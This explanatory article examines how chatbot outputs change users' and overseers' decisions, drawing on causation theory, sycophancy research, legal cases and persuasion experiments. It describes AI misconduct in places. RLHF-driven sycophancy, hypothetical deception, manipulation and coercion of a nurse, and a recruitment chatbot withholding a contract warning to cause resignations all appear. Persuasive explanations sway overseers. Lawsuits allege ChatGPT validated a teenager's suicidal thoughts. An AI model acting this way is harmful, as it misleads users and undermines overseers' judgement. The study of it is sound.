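# How AI outputs influence the decisions of users and overseers

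## How an AI output can change a human decision

AI systems affect people mainly through outputs that a person can read or act on, such as answers, recommendations, rankings, messages and refusals. Users rely on these outputs for their own purposes, while overseers are responsible for judging, approving, correcting or stopping the system. Research on how outputs change either group's decisions draws on psychology, statistics and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Much of the recent work concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text from very large collections of it.

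People now commonly ask chatbots what to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of conversations in a sample from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance from Claude, the company's chatbot, and that 26% of those concerned work and careers. The running example here is a typical question, whether to take a job.

### From the answer to the consequence

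A nurse has a job offer from a hospital in another city, with better pay and more night shifts. She describes it to a chatbot, asks whether she should accept, and gets a reply in favour of accepting.

The reply is the output. It may change a belief, such as her estimate of how tiring the nights will be. The new belief may tip her decision, and the decision then has consequences that depend on much else besides (the manager, the rent). A causal diagram shows this as a graph in which each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects:

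output → belief → decision → consequence

The diagram should also include a variable for the nurse's leaning before she typed anything. A nurse who is already keen to go will describe the offer warmly, so her leaning affects the output through her question. It also affects the decision directly, since a keen nurse tends to take the job with or without a chatbot. Some outputs affect the decision while hardly changing her beliefs. For example, an assistant that drafts the acceptance email makes it easier for a nurse who has already made up her mind to say yes.

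Each link between stages needs its own evidence, because an effect at one stage can fade at the next. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the AI advisers much more convincing and trustworthy than the human ones, but there was no statistically significant difference in donations between any two groups. Donations averaged £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after none.

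People can also follow an AI's advice without benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British residents talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice reported following it, but the advice group's well-being had changed no differently from the control group's.

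### Influence as a comparison

The reply influenced the nurse if she believes or decides something different from what she would have under some alternative. This is the simplest of several rival philosophical accounts of causation. Anyone who claims influence has to state the alternative, because the size and even the direction of the influence depend on it. An encouraging reply might make her more likely to accept than no reply would, but less likely than a hospital leaflet with photographs of the staff flats would.

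*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of two kinds of AI answer. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to affirm what they had done or did not. People who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the affirming replies and how much from the more critical ones. Separating the two effects would require another group who talked to nobody.

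No one can watch the same nurse decide both with and without the reply. Conversation records do not help much either. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Comparing nurses who consulted a chatbot with nurses who did not fails to solve the problem, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Luettgau and colleagues ran into a version of this. Participants who followed the chatbot's advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who ignored it, but the advice may not have caused the difference, because the same pattern held for advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

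Random assignment avoids the problem. If a coin toss decides who sees the reply, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. In the diagram, an arrow from the coin toss replaces every arrow that led into the output. The people who got no advice then show what the advised people would have done without it.

Suppose 200 nurses with similar offers take part in such an experiment. Of the 100 who get the chatbot's advice, 60 accept the job, compared with 45 of the 100 who get none. The estimated effect of the advice is the difference, 15 percentage points. With groups this small, chance can shift the estimate a lot, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to about 29 points.

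Researchers often report the same result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not, so the advised nurses' odds of accepting are 60/40, or 1.5, and the unadvised nurses' odds are 45/55, or about 0.82. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.82, or about 1.83. Advised nurses were a third likelier to accept, not 83% likelier, since 60 is a third more than 45. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the choice was without advice. If only 5% of people would otherwise make a choice, an odds ratio of 1.83 would raise that share to 8.8%, an increase of less than 4 percentage points.

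The same arithmetic applies to the advice-following figures from Luettgau and colleagues. Of the people who talked about hobbies, 59.5% reported following the chatbot's advice. The share was 16 percentage points higher among people who talked about personal problems, a relative increase of 27% and an odds ratio of about 2.1. These figures don't measure the share of decisions that the chatbot changed, because the two groups received advice about different things, some people will have followed advice to do what they had already planned, and the data are self-reported.

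An average also leaves open whose decision changed. In the nurse experiment, the 15-point effect is compatible with very different populations, of which these are the two extremes:

| How a nurse would respond | Fewest decisions changed | Most decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts with or without the advice | 45 | 5 |
| Declines with or without the advice | 40 | 0 |
| Accepts only with the advice | 15 | 55 |
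| Declines only with the advice | 0 | 40 |

Both columns show 60 acceptances with the advice and 45 without it. The advice changed 15 decisions in 100 in the left column, all from rejection to acceptance, and 95 in the right column, where most of the changes cancelled out. The experiment can't distinguish between these two cases, and the advice could change many decisions even if its average effect were zero.

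The donation experiment does not prove that AI advice changed no one's decision. Maier and colleagues asked people in both advice groups for a provisional figure before the conversation. Five later changed their figure by more than £50, two after talking to the AI and three after talking to a person, and four of the five chose to keep more of the money. Those shifts suggest that advice may have changed some decisions, but the people who got no advice never gave a provisional figure, so we can't know how many would have changed their minds without advice. The evidence that AI advice and no advice led to the same average donation is also fairly weak, because the observed donations were only about 2.4 times as probable if there was no difference as they were if there was one.

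### Persuasion and its neighbours

Two outputs with equally large effects can work in ways that most people would judge very differently. Persuasion is influence through communication that aims to change a belief or a choice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition common in social science, in which persuasion is intentional, involves no coercion and works through symbols, usually language. A reply that sets out the pay, the hours and the rents in the new city, and argues from them that the nurse should go, is unobjectionable persuasion. It is harder to say whether a chatbot can intend anything, but a workable test is whether the system chose the output partly because it would change the belief or choice.

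Deception causes a false belief through false or misleading communication. If the system falsely claims that staff turnover at the new hospital is low to get her to accept, it deceives her. The same claim made by mistake is an error, though it may harm her just as much.

Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, though researchers disagree about where it begins. It can be done using only true statements. Suppose a nurse who is choosing between two jobs tells a chatbot that her mother is ill, and the chatbot brings up her mother in message after message until she feels too guilty to compare the jobs.

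Coercion works by threats or by removing acceptable options. If a user is considering a job offer, an assistant with access to her email coerces her by threatening to forward her private complaints to her current employer unless she accepts. A nudge is much milder, because it changes how the options appear but leaves them all available and about as easy to choose. For example, an app might show her a draft acceptance first and put "ask for another week" one tap further away.

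### Training on human feedback, and sycophancy

The nurse's chatbot may also favour acceptance because she sounded as if she wanted to accept. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a person at the expense of accuracy, and one source of it is how companies train chatbots. A model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant, so developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers so that a larger difference between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Then they adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people who compare answers tend to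 prefer agreement, the reward model learns to give agreeable answers higher scores, and the chatbot learns to produce them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees half the time with users who hold a mistaken belief. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction and β is 1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and agreement rises from 50% to 73%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just under 3%, so the same biased reward adds few wrong answers when the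 model already corrects almost every such user.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Human feedback can therefore make a chatbot either more or less likely to agree with a user's mistake, and in this test it favoured correction on most questions. Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake.

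Estimates of how common sycophancy is vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. Anthropic, using a version of Claude as the judge, found it in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations and in 18% of those where the person pushed back. Maier and colleagues found that 87% of their AI advisers affirmed the person's plan for how much to give to charity, against 47% of the human ones. The 87% is better read as a rate of agreeableness than of sycophancy, because that decision has no correct answer and affirming a reasonable plan doesn't make the advice less accurate.

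### Overseers, and the assumption of independent judgement

The nurse is a user. Overseers include someone at the chatbot company who reads her conversation to decide whether the reply was sound, and a rater who compares answers during training. One person can hold both roles, such as a programmer who asks for code and then has to approve it.

AI outputs can also influence overseers, including through text meant to help them check the AI's work. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a worker earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation written by the model. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to accept the prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The participants were online volunteers without special training,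 so the result may not carry over to professionals, but it gives some reason to doubt that a written justification will help a person catch the model's mistakes.

It also bears on a basic assumption of alignment theory. The usual plan is to find out what people want, express it as a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), train the system to maximise the score, and let people correct whatever goes wrong. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that this treats human goals as "stable, predefined and exogenous", meaning that they come from outside the interaction. They argue that interacting with an AI system can change both the goals it should serve and the feedback meant to correct it. The nurse might care more about salary after the conversation than she did before, and might rate the conversation highly because of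 that change.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, criticise the standard causal diagram because no arrow leads into the node for human evaluation. They argue for diagrams with loops, in which AI systems shape human intentions and those intentions shape the systems. One can avoid the loops by drawing the person separately at each moment, so that yesterday's output affects today's judgement and today's judgement affects tomorrow's output. Either way, the diagram needs an arrow from the AI's output to the person's judgement, which the standard diagram lacks.

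When an AI can change what a person wants, it is no longer obvious what a well-aligned system should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up content with habits that would have horrified her at the start. In the paper's mathematical model, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change, so the same outcome can get a bad score from the earlier Alice and a good one from the later Alice. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose score should count. Each either permitted influence that seems undesirable or made the system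 too cautious to be of much use.

In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, a single conversation with an AI model about a donation did not measurably change what people gave on average. The clearest sign of influence was that participants changed the model's advice. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversations with participants, when it suggested an amount at all, the average was £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. The researchers attribute this difference to the model accommodating the people it was talking to. Anyone who had tested the model alone would have expected far more generous advice than participants received.

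## Pushing, enabling and blocking: accounts of causation and agency

The nurse would have to resign from her present job to take the new one. Suppose she discusses this with the chatbot one evening, it replies in favour of leaving, and she hands in her notice the next morning. The chatbot may have pushed her into resigning, helped her do what she wanted anyway, or made no difference. To tell these apart, we need an account of what a cause is and, because she made the final choice herself, an account of how one agent can be responsible for what another does.

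### Whether the resignation depended on the reply

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. He used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, to work out what would otherwise have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that the answer depends on how similar these worlds are to one another. Roughly, we look at the worlds most like ours in which the chatbot did not send that reply and check whether she still resigns.

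We also need to know what to hold fixed when we imagine that a supposed cause had not happened. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) keeps history as it was up to that point. Suppose a barometer falls before a storm. If it had not fallen, the air pressure would still have been low and the storm would still have come, so the barometer did not cause the storm. It would wrongly count as a cause if we inferred from the steady barometer that the pressure had been high. An agreeable chatbot is a little like the barometer, since its tone follows the mood of the nurse's messages. When we imagine a cooler reply, we should keep her mood and her eager messages as they were.

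Bernstein, in *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence*, credits Lewis with laying the groundwork for interventionist theories, which describe causation in terms of possible experiments. In the best-known version, James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while suitable other variables stay fixed. An intervention must override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be unconnected with anything else that affects Y. Replacing the encouraging reply with a critical one after the nurse has sent her message would qualify, and the practical way to do this is to assign replies at random. Asking her to write a less eager message would not qualify, because writing it might change her mind before she read any reply.

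Both accounts run into difficulty when a second cause would have produced the same effect without the first. Suppose the nurse's sister was going to ring the next day with the same advice, and would have convinced her. The nurse would then have resigned even without the chatbot, so a simple comparison suggests that the chatbot did not cause her resignation. Lewis calls this preemption. In his standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

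Lewis's solution is to say that C influences E if a substantial range of small changes to C would change whether, when or how E happens. He compares this to investigating a machine by wiggling one part at a time and seeing what else moves. If the reply had recommended giving two months' notice instead of one, or telling her manager in person, the nurse would have done so. Changes to what the sister planned to say would have made no difference, because the nurse resigned before the phone rang. The chatbot therefore influenced the resignation and the sister did not. Influence also comes in degrees, so a detailed plan that the nurse followed line by line would have influenced the resignation more than a bare "yes, go".

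Lewis uses the same test when two advisers speak at once. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the major whenever the two disagree. The major's order is the cause, because the soldiers would have acted differently if he had given a different order, but not if only the sergeant had. Similarly, if a nurse always sides with her sister against the chatbot and both advise her to resign, her sister's advice is the cause. If either one's advice alone would have led her to resign and she gives neither priority, it is a true tie, and Lewis sets such cases aside because people have no settled opinion about them. In a tie, an experiment that removed only the chatbot or only the sister would find no effect. It would also have to remove both together to show that the advice mattered.

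Whether the backup matters depends on why someone is asking. A hospital deciding whether to block the chatbot on its network should take into account that the nurse would have resigned even without it. If the question is only what persuaded her, the answer is still the chatbot.

A backup can also do nothing. Suppose an assistant monitors the nurse's messages and would argue for resigning if she wavered, but she never wavers. This is a version of a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist stands ready to control a man's brain but never needs to. The nurse would have resigned even if her original inclination had been different, because the assistant would have stepped in. Lewis still counts her inclination as a cause, because it influenced the outcome in two steps. First, it led her to settle on a plan, and so the assistant stayed silent. Then, once it was too late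 for the assistant to step in, a different plan would have led to a different outcome. Lewis concludes that the decision and the responsibility are hers.

Jonathan Schaffer's reply to Lewis, *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one of its cases, Pam causes Vic's electrocution by pressing a button, although the press does not influence the electrocution in Lewis's sense. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, finds a counterexample by Ned Hall more damaging than Schaffer's, because Hall's lacks the stepwise influence that would allow Lewis's theory to classify it correctly. This dispute matters less for advice than for button presses, because advice usually contains many details that could have been different and that a person might have acted on.

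### Which way the nurse was leaning

Pushing and enabling differ in what the person was inclined to do beforehand. A chatbot might push a contented nurse to resign by talking her into it, or enable an unhappy nurse to resign by telling her how. Neither nurse would have resigned without the chatbot's reply, so dependence on the reply does not by itself separate pushing from enabling.

The linguist Leonard Talmy built this difference into a theory of verbs such as "make", "let", "help" and "prevent". Building on work he published in 1988, Talmy (2000), in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, analyses these verbs as descriptions of two opposing forces. One belongs to the Agonist, the thing whose behaviour is at issue, which tends towards either action or rest. The other belongs to the Antagonist, and the stronger force determines what happens. If wind keeps a ball rolling, the ball tends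 to stop but the wind is stronger. If a ball keeps rolling despite stiff grass, the ball tends to move and the grass is too weak to stop it. In Talmy's scheme, causing means that the Agonist does the opposite of what it tended to do.

Talmy extends the scheme to people by analogy. A message that someone understands as a reason to act takes the place of a physical push. "Urge" describes pressure whose result is still open, and "persuade" describes pressure that has succeeded. The person under pressure may be reluctant, relent or refuse.

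Wolff (2007), in *Representing Causation*, turned these ideas into a psychological model and tested it by asking people to categorise animations of objects whose paths came from a physics simulator. People's descriptions of the animations closely matched the model's predictions. His experiments also extended the approach to social causation. Wolff and Barbey (2015), in *Causal reasoning with forces*, illustrate the model with a motorboat, a bank of fans and a cone. The boat moves in the direction of the resultant, which is the sum of its own force and the force of the fans. If the boat heads away from the cone and the fans blow it back, the fans cause it to reach the cone. If it heads for the cone and the fans blow the same way, they help it get there. If it heads for the cone and the fans drive it off, they prevent it from getting there.

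The table applies these distinctions to the nurse. The first three patterns follow Wolff and Barbey, and the last puts Talmy's "despite" in the same terms.

| Pattern | Was she inclined to resign? | Did the reply press the same way as her inclination? | Did she resign? | What the reply did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | No | No | Yes | Pushed: she meant to stay and it talked her into leaving |
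| ENABLE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enabled: she meant to leave and it explained how to give notice |
| PREVENT | Yes | No | No | Blocked: she meant to leave and it talked her out of it |
| DESPITE | Yes | No | Yes | Opposed her, but she left anyway |

The nurse may also stay even though the reply favoured leaving, or stay when both she and the reply favoured staying. These are DESPITE and ENABLE again, with staying as the result of interest. Likewise, preventing her from leaving is the same event as causing her to stay, so anyone who uses these labels has to name the result first.

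The ENABLE row also omits the counterfactual account's requirement that the reply make a difference. A nurse who was certain to resign, and who read an encouraging reply on the way to her manager's office, fits the pattern even if the reply changed nothing. To say that a reply enabled a decision, we need evidence that the person already leaned that way and that the reply made the decision possible or easier.

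A person's inclination can be hard to identify. Talmy notes that English often describes a person as divided, as when someone "holds herself back" from replying. A nurse who wants to leave the ward but feels she owes it to her colleagues to stay has two inclinations, and a chatbot that dwells on her tiredness could count as enabling the first or overcoming the second. Wozny questions the broader idea that things have an intrinsic tendency, arguing that it has no counterpart in pre-Newtonian theories of force or in people's intuitive physics. This argument weakens Talmy's claim to have found a shared way of thinking about force. It matters less for decisions, because people can tell researchers beforehand what they are inclined to do.

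### When the user's own choice comes in between

Unlike a bottle that breaks, the nurse who resigned made a choice. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made this difference central to *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), their study of how courts and ordinary speakers trace consequences back to people. They found that people usually trace a consequence back no further than a free, deliberate and informed act. If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze spreads the flames, that person caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

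An act has to be fairly voluntary to break the causal chain in this way. Threats, mistakes, deception and mental disturbance can all make it less voluntary. If the nurse resigns because the chatbot falsely told her that the ward was closing, her decision is uninformed, and its consequences still trace back to the chatbot's reply.

Hart and Honoré also describe two ways of being responsible for an act that another person performs freely. The first is to induce it. The other person must understand what the inducer said or did, must have it as at least part of their reason for acting, and must form the intention only afterwards. Normally the inducer also intends the act. The timing requirement closely matches the distinction between pushing and enabling, because nobody can induce the nurse to do what she has already decided to do.

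The other way is to provide an opportunity that one had a duty to guard against. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a 1948 English case, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because theft was what locking the door would have guarded against. If an assistant left the nurse's draft resignation open on a shared computer and a spiteful colleague sent it, that would raise a similar question about its maker's liability.

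On this account, a sound, honest reply that leaves the nurse to weigh the arguments can still induce her to resign. Saying so doesn't necessarily criticize the reply, because people often induce each other to do sensible things. Whether anyone is to blame depends on the advice and on the duties of whoever gave it.

### Whether the system intended the result

Inducement normally involves intention. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a formal test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which leaves aside whether the system has any inner experience. In their account, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is part of its reason for choosing its policy, the rule by which it selects actions. To test whether an outcome was intended, we suppose that it would happen whichever policy the agent chose. If some other policy would then serve the agent at least as well, the outcome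 was part of why the agent chose its policy.

Suppose a recruitment firm's chatbot earns 10 points whenever a user resigns and loses 1 point for an encouraging reply, because some users find such replies pushy. An encouraging reply leads 60% of users to resign, for an average score of 5, and a balanced reply leads 40% to resign, for an average of 4, so the chatbot sends the encouraging one. If the same 60% would resign whatever it sent, the balanced reply would score 6 and the encouraging one still only 5, so the chatbot would have no reason to encourage anyone. It therefore sent the encouraging reply in order to get users to resign, which means it intended the resignations.

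A second chatbot maximises users' ratings of its replies. Users rate encouraging replies 9 out of 10 and balanced ones 7, and they give the rating before they decide anything about their jobs. If the resignations were guaranteed whichever reply it sent, the ratings would stay the same and the chatbot would still prefer to encourage. If a rating of 9 were guaranteed, the two replies would be equally good. This chatbot therefore intended the high ratings, and the resignations were a side effect. Both chatbots send the nurse the same reply and change her decision by the same amount, but only the first fits the idea of persuasion as an attempt to change a choice, while the second is closer to sycophancy.

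The definition corrects an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which defined intending to bring about an outcome by focusing on the best outcome that could result from the agent's policy. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the earlier definition could imply that an agent intended to bring about things it couldn't influence, and could miss outcomes that were plainly its reason for acting. In one example, an algorithm's user may watch something or fall asleep, and the earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the watching only when the user falls asleep.

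The new definition is hard to apply to a commercial chatbot because outsiders rarely know what score its training maximised or which alternatives were open to it, but they can test its behaviour. If a chatbot stops arguing for resignation once it is told that the nurse has already given notice, her resignation may have been its aim. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot whose only aim was to be useful would also stop.

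### Missing warnings, removed obstacles and mutual pressure

Now suppose the nurse's contract requires her to repay £3,000 of training costs if she leaves before June, and the chatbot never mentions it. She would have waited if she had known. Her early resignation therefore depends on the missing warning, so a counterfactual account counts the omission as a cause. But the resignation also depends on the silence of her sister, her union representative and everyone else who could have told her. Lewis accepts that all these omissions are causes. He points out that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us all alive, and argues that we don't mention most such causes because they are obvious or irrelevant.

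In *For Want of a Nail*, Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht (2010) argue that a pure dependence theory counts too many absences as causes. If Peter's car stops because he did not fill the tank, the theory would also count the Queen of England's failure to fill it as a cause. They propose that an absence is a cause only when someone or something removes a force, or when an anticipated force never appears. In their example, a man knocks away the jack holding up a car, and the car falls for lack of a jack.

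A chatbot that used to point out repayment clauses and stopped after an update fits this pattern well, as does one sold as a contract checker, but a translation app that rendered the contract into Polish without comment does not. People's expectations depend partly on advertising and custom, so a company could make its omissions look less like causes by promising very little. Hart and Honoré's approach has a similar weakness where it relies on customary precautions. Intention gives a firmer answer in one kind of case. If the recruitment firm's chatbot left out the clause because mentioning it would have prevented a resignation the firm wanted, then it withheld the warning to bring about that resignation.

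Omitting an option can also block a choice. If the nurse would have preferred a year's unpaid leave and the chatbot lists only "stay" and "resign", it keeps an option from her without arguing against it. The PREVENT row of the table does not describe this well, because the chatbot exerts no opposing force on her, but comparing her choice with the one she would have made from a complete list does.

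Removing an obstacle is the opposite case. Suppose the nurse wants to leave but believes her contract forbids it until the autumn, and the chatbot correctly tells her she has misread it. Lewis discusses this structure as double prevention. A fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber hits its target. The bombing depends on the pilot, although he never touched the bomber or the target. Whether the pilot makes a difference also depends on events elsewhere. If the interceptor had been about to turn back on orders, shooting it down would not have affected the bombing. Similarly, the chatbot's correction makes no difference if the hospital was going to send every nurse a clear summary of the contract that afternoon.

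Talmy distinguishes letting from helping. Pulling a plug lets out water that could not otherwise have escaped, whereas smoothing a slope helps logs that would have rolled down it anyway. The chatbot let the nurse leave if her mistake would otherwise have kept her in the job, and helped her leave if the mistake would only have slowed her down. Wolff and Barbey put letting and helping in the same category. The chatbot did not supply any of her wish to go in either case, so her resignation may depend entirely on the reply even though the reply did not push her at all. Most people would hold the chatbot's maker responsible only if the obstacle was there to protect her, as a day's delay before an assistant sends anything irreversible would be.

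Finally, the nurse may press on the chatbot while it presses on her. She asks whether to resign, gets a cautious answer, writes back more insistently, gets a warmer answer, and resigns. Talmy's scheme requires us to choose whose behaviour is at issue, so it describes each half of the exchange separately. It is easier to put the messages in order:

first message → cautious reply → second message → warm reply → decision

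Lewis's chains of influence have the odd consequence that a reply can argue against a decision and still help to bring it about. He accepts that if rain protects a forest from lightning in May, and the forest is therefore still there to burn in June, the rain was a cause of the June fire. By the same reasoning, the cautious reply was a cause of the resignation if it annoyed the nurse into writing the message that drew the warm reply.

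Intervening at a single step makes this more precise. If we replace the cautious reply and let the conversation continue, we measure the reply's total effect, including the effects of everything it led to. If we keep the later messages as they were, we measure only its direct effect on the nurse, which can have the opposite sign from the total effect.

Often there is no way to divide the credit between the nurse and the chatbot. Suppose she would have resigned only if she pressed for approval and the chatbot gave it. If either had been missing, she would not have resigned, so each accounts for 100% of the resignation.

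### Whether pressure on a belief can be measured

The main objection to talk of forces is that pressure on a belief has no unit. Physicists measure force in newtons, but there is no equivalent for the nurse's reluctance or the strength of the reply. The explanation therefore risks being circular, because if her resignation is the only evidence that the reply was stronger than her reluctance, then the reply's strength does not explain why she resigned. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for physical events. They assume that people judge the direction of forces fairly accurately but not their size, because most scenes are compatible with a wide range of sizes.

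One reply is that experiments can supply a unit. In the imaginary trial of 200 nurses, 45% accepted the new job without advice and 60% with it, so the log odds of accepting were about −0.20 without the advice and 0.41 with it. We can treat −0.20 as the group's inclination and the difference, 0.61, as the force of the advice. Wolff and Barbey suggest something similar when they compare a tendency to a prior probability, since both describe what will happen before other factors come in. In their model, however, a tendency does not express uncertainty.

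Unless these numbers predict something new, they are only a description. Suppose a second trial finds that a pay rise from the current employer, with no chatbot, reduces acceptances from 45% to 30%, which is a force of −0.65. If the forces add, nurses who get both the advice and the pay rise should have log odds of about −0.24, so 44% of them should accept. A result of 20% would show that the two do not combine like forces, perhaps because a pay rise makes people distrust the advice. However, adding percentage points instead of log odds predicts 45%, and only an enormous trial could distinguish that from 44%. The two scales would be easier to tell apart with choices that are very rare or very common to begin with.

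This answers the objection for groups, but only partly for individuals. The same advice may have a force of 0.61 among nurses and almost none among surgeons. To find out which nurses it pushed and which it enabled, researchers would have to ask each nurse, before she saw the reply, what she was inclined to do, as Maier and colleagues did with their donors. But asking can itself affect the decision, because a person who has just stated a preference may feel bound to stick to it.

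### The wrongful-death suits

Two American lawsuits have raised these questions about real deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot role-play service, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself earlier that year. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

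The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant over several months, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information that helped him act on them, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In the table's terms, they claim that ChatGPT pushed him, enabled him, and blocked him from getting help. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

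Both arguments concern factual cause. Californian courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, but the courts make an exception for independent causes that would each have been enough alone, as with the nurse's two advisers. A long-standing inclination does not settle the matter, because a person who was already at risk might still have lived without the replies. The parents have to establish causation for one person, without a control group. Statistical studies of harmful conversations could support their claim but not prove it.

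The parties also dispute foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. The Raines point out that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. They later amended their complaint to allege that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards before his death. If that is true, it also helps their case with the problem of omissions, because OpenAI would have removed a protection rather than failed to provide one. OpenAI described his use of ChatGPT as unforeseeable misuse, citing terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safety measures.

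American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free intervening act that broke the chain of causation, as Hart and Honoré's principle would suggest, but they recognised exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a Californian appeal court held that a negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse to suicide. The court set a less demanding standard for defendants who intended to cause serious mental distress. The Raines' claim that the conversations worsened Adam's state of mind therefore bears on whether his act was free as well as on whether ChatGPT contributed to it. OpenAI attributed the harm partly to his failure to heed warnings and to other people's failure to respond to his distress. A Californian law in force since January 2026 prevents AI companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously,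 although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

In Garcia's case the company relied mainly on the constitutional protection of speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She ruled on whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, and did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. By early 2026 the Raines' case had not reached trial, and no jury had decided causation in either suit.

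## AI against expert human persuaders

The most demanding test of AI's persuasiveness is a comparison with a skilled person who has prepared for the same conversation and is paid more for succeeding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

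### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI model or a human persuader, who argued for the statement by text message. Participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. They could stop after two exchanges and had to stop after ten. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

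An active control group also chatted with an AI, GPT-4o, but about a neutral, non-political subject. People often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice, and the control group shows how much of that to expect. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people they talked to and the control group, after adjusting for everyone's initial agreement. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everybody moved by 5 points or that one person in ten moved by 50.

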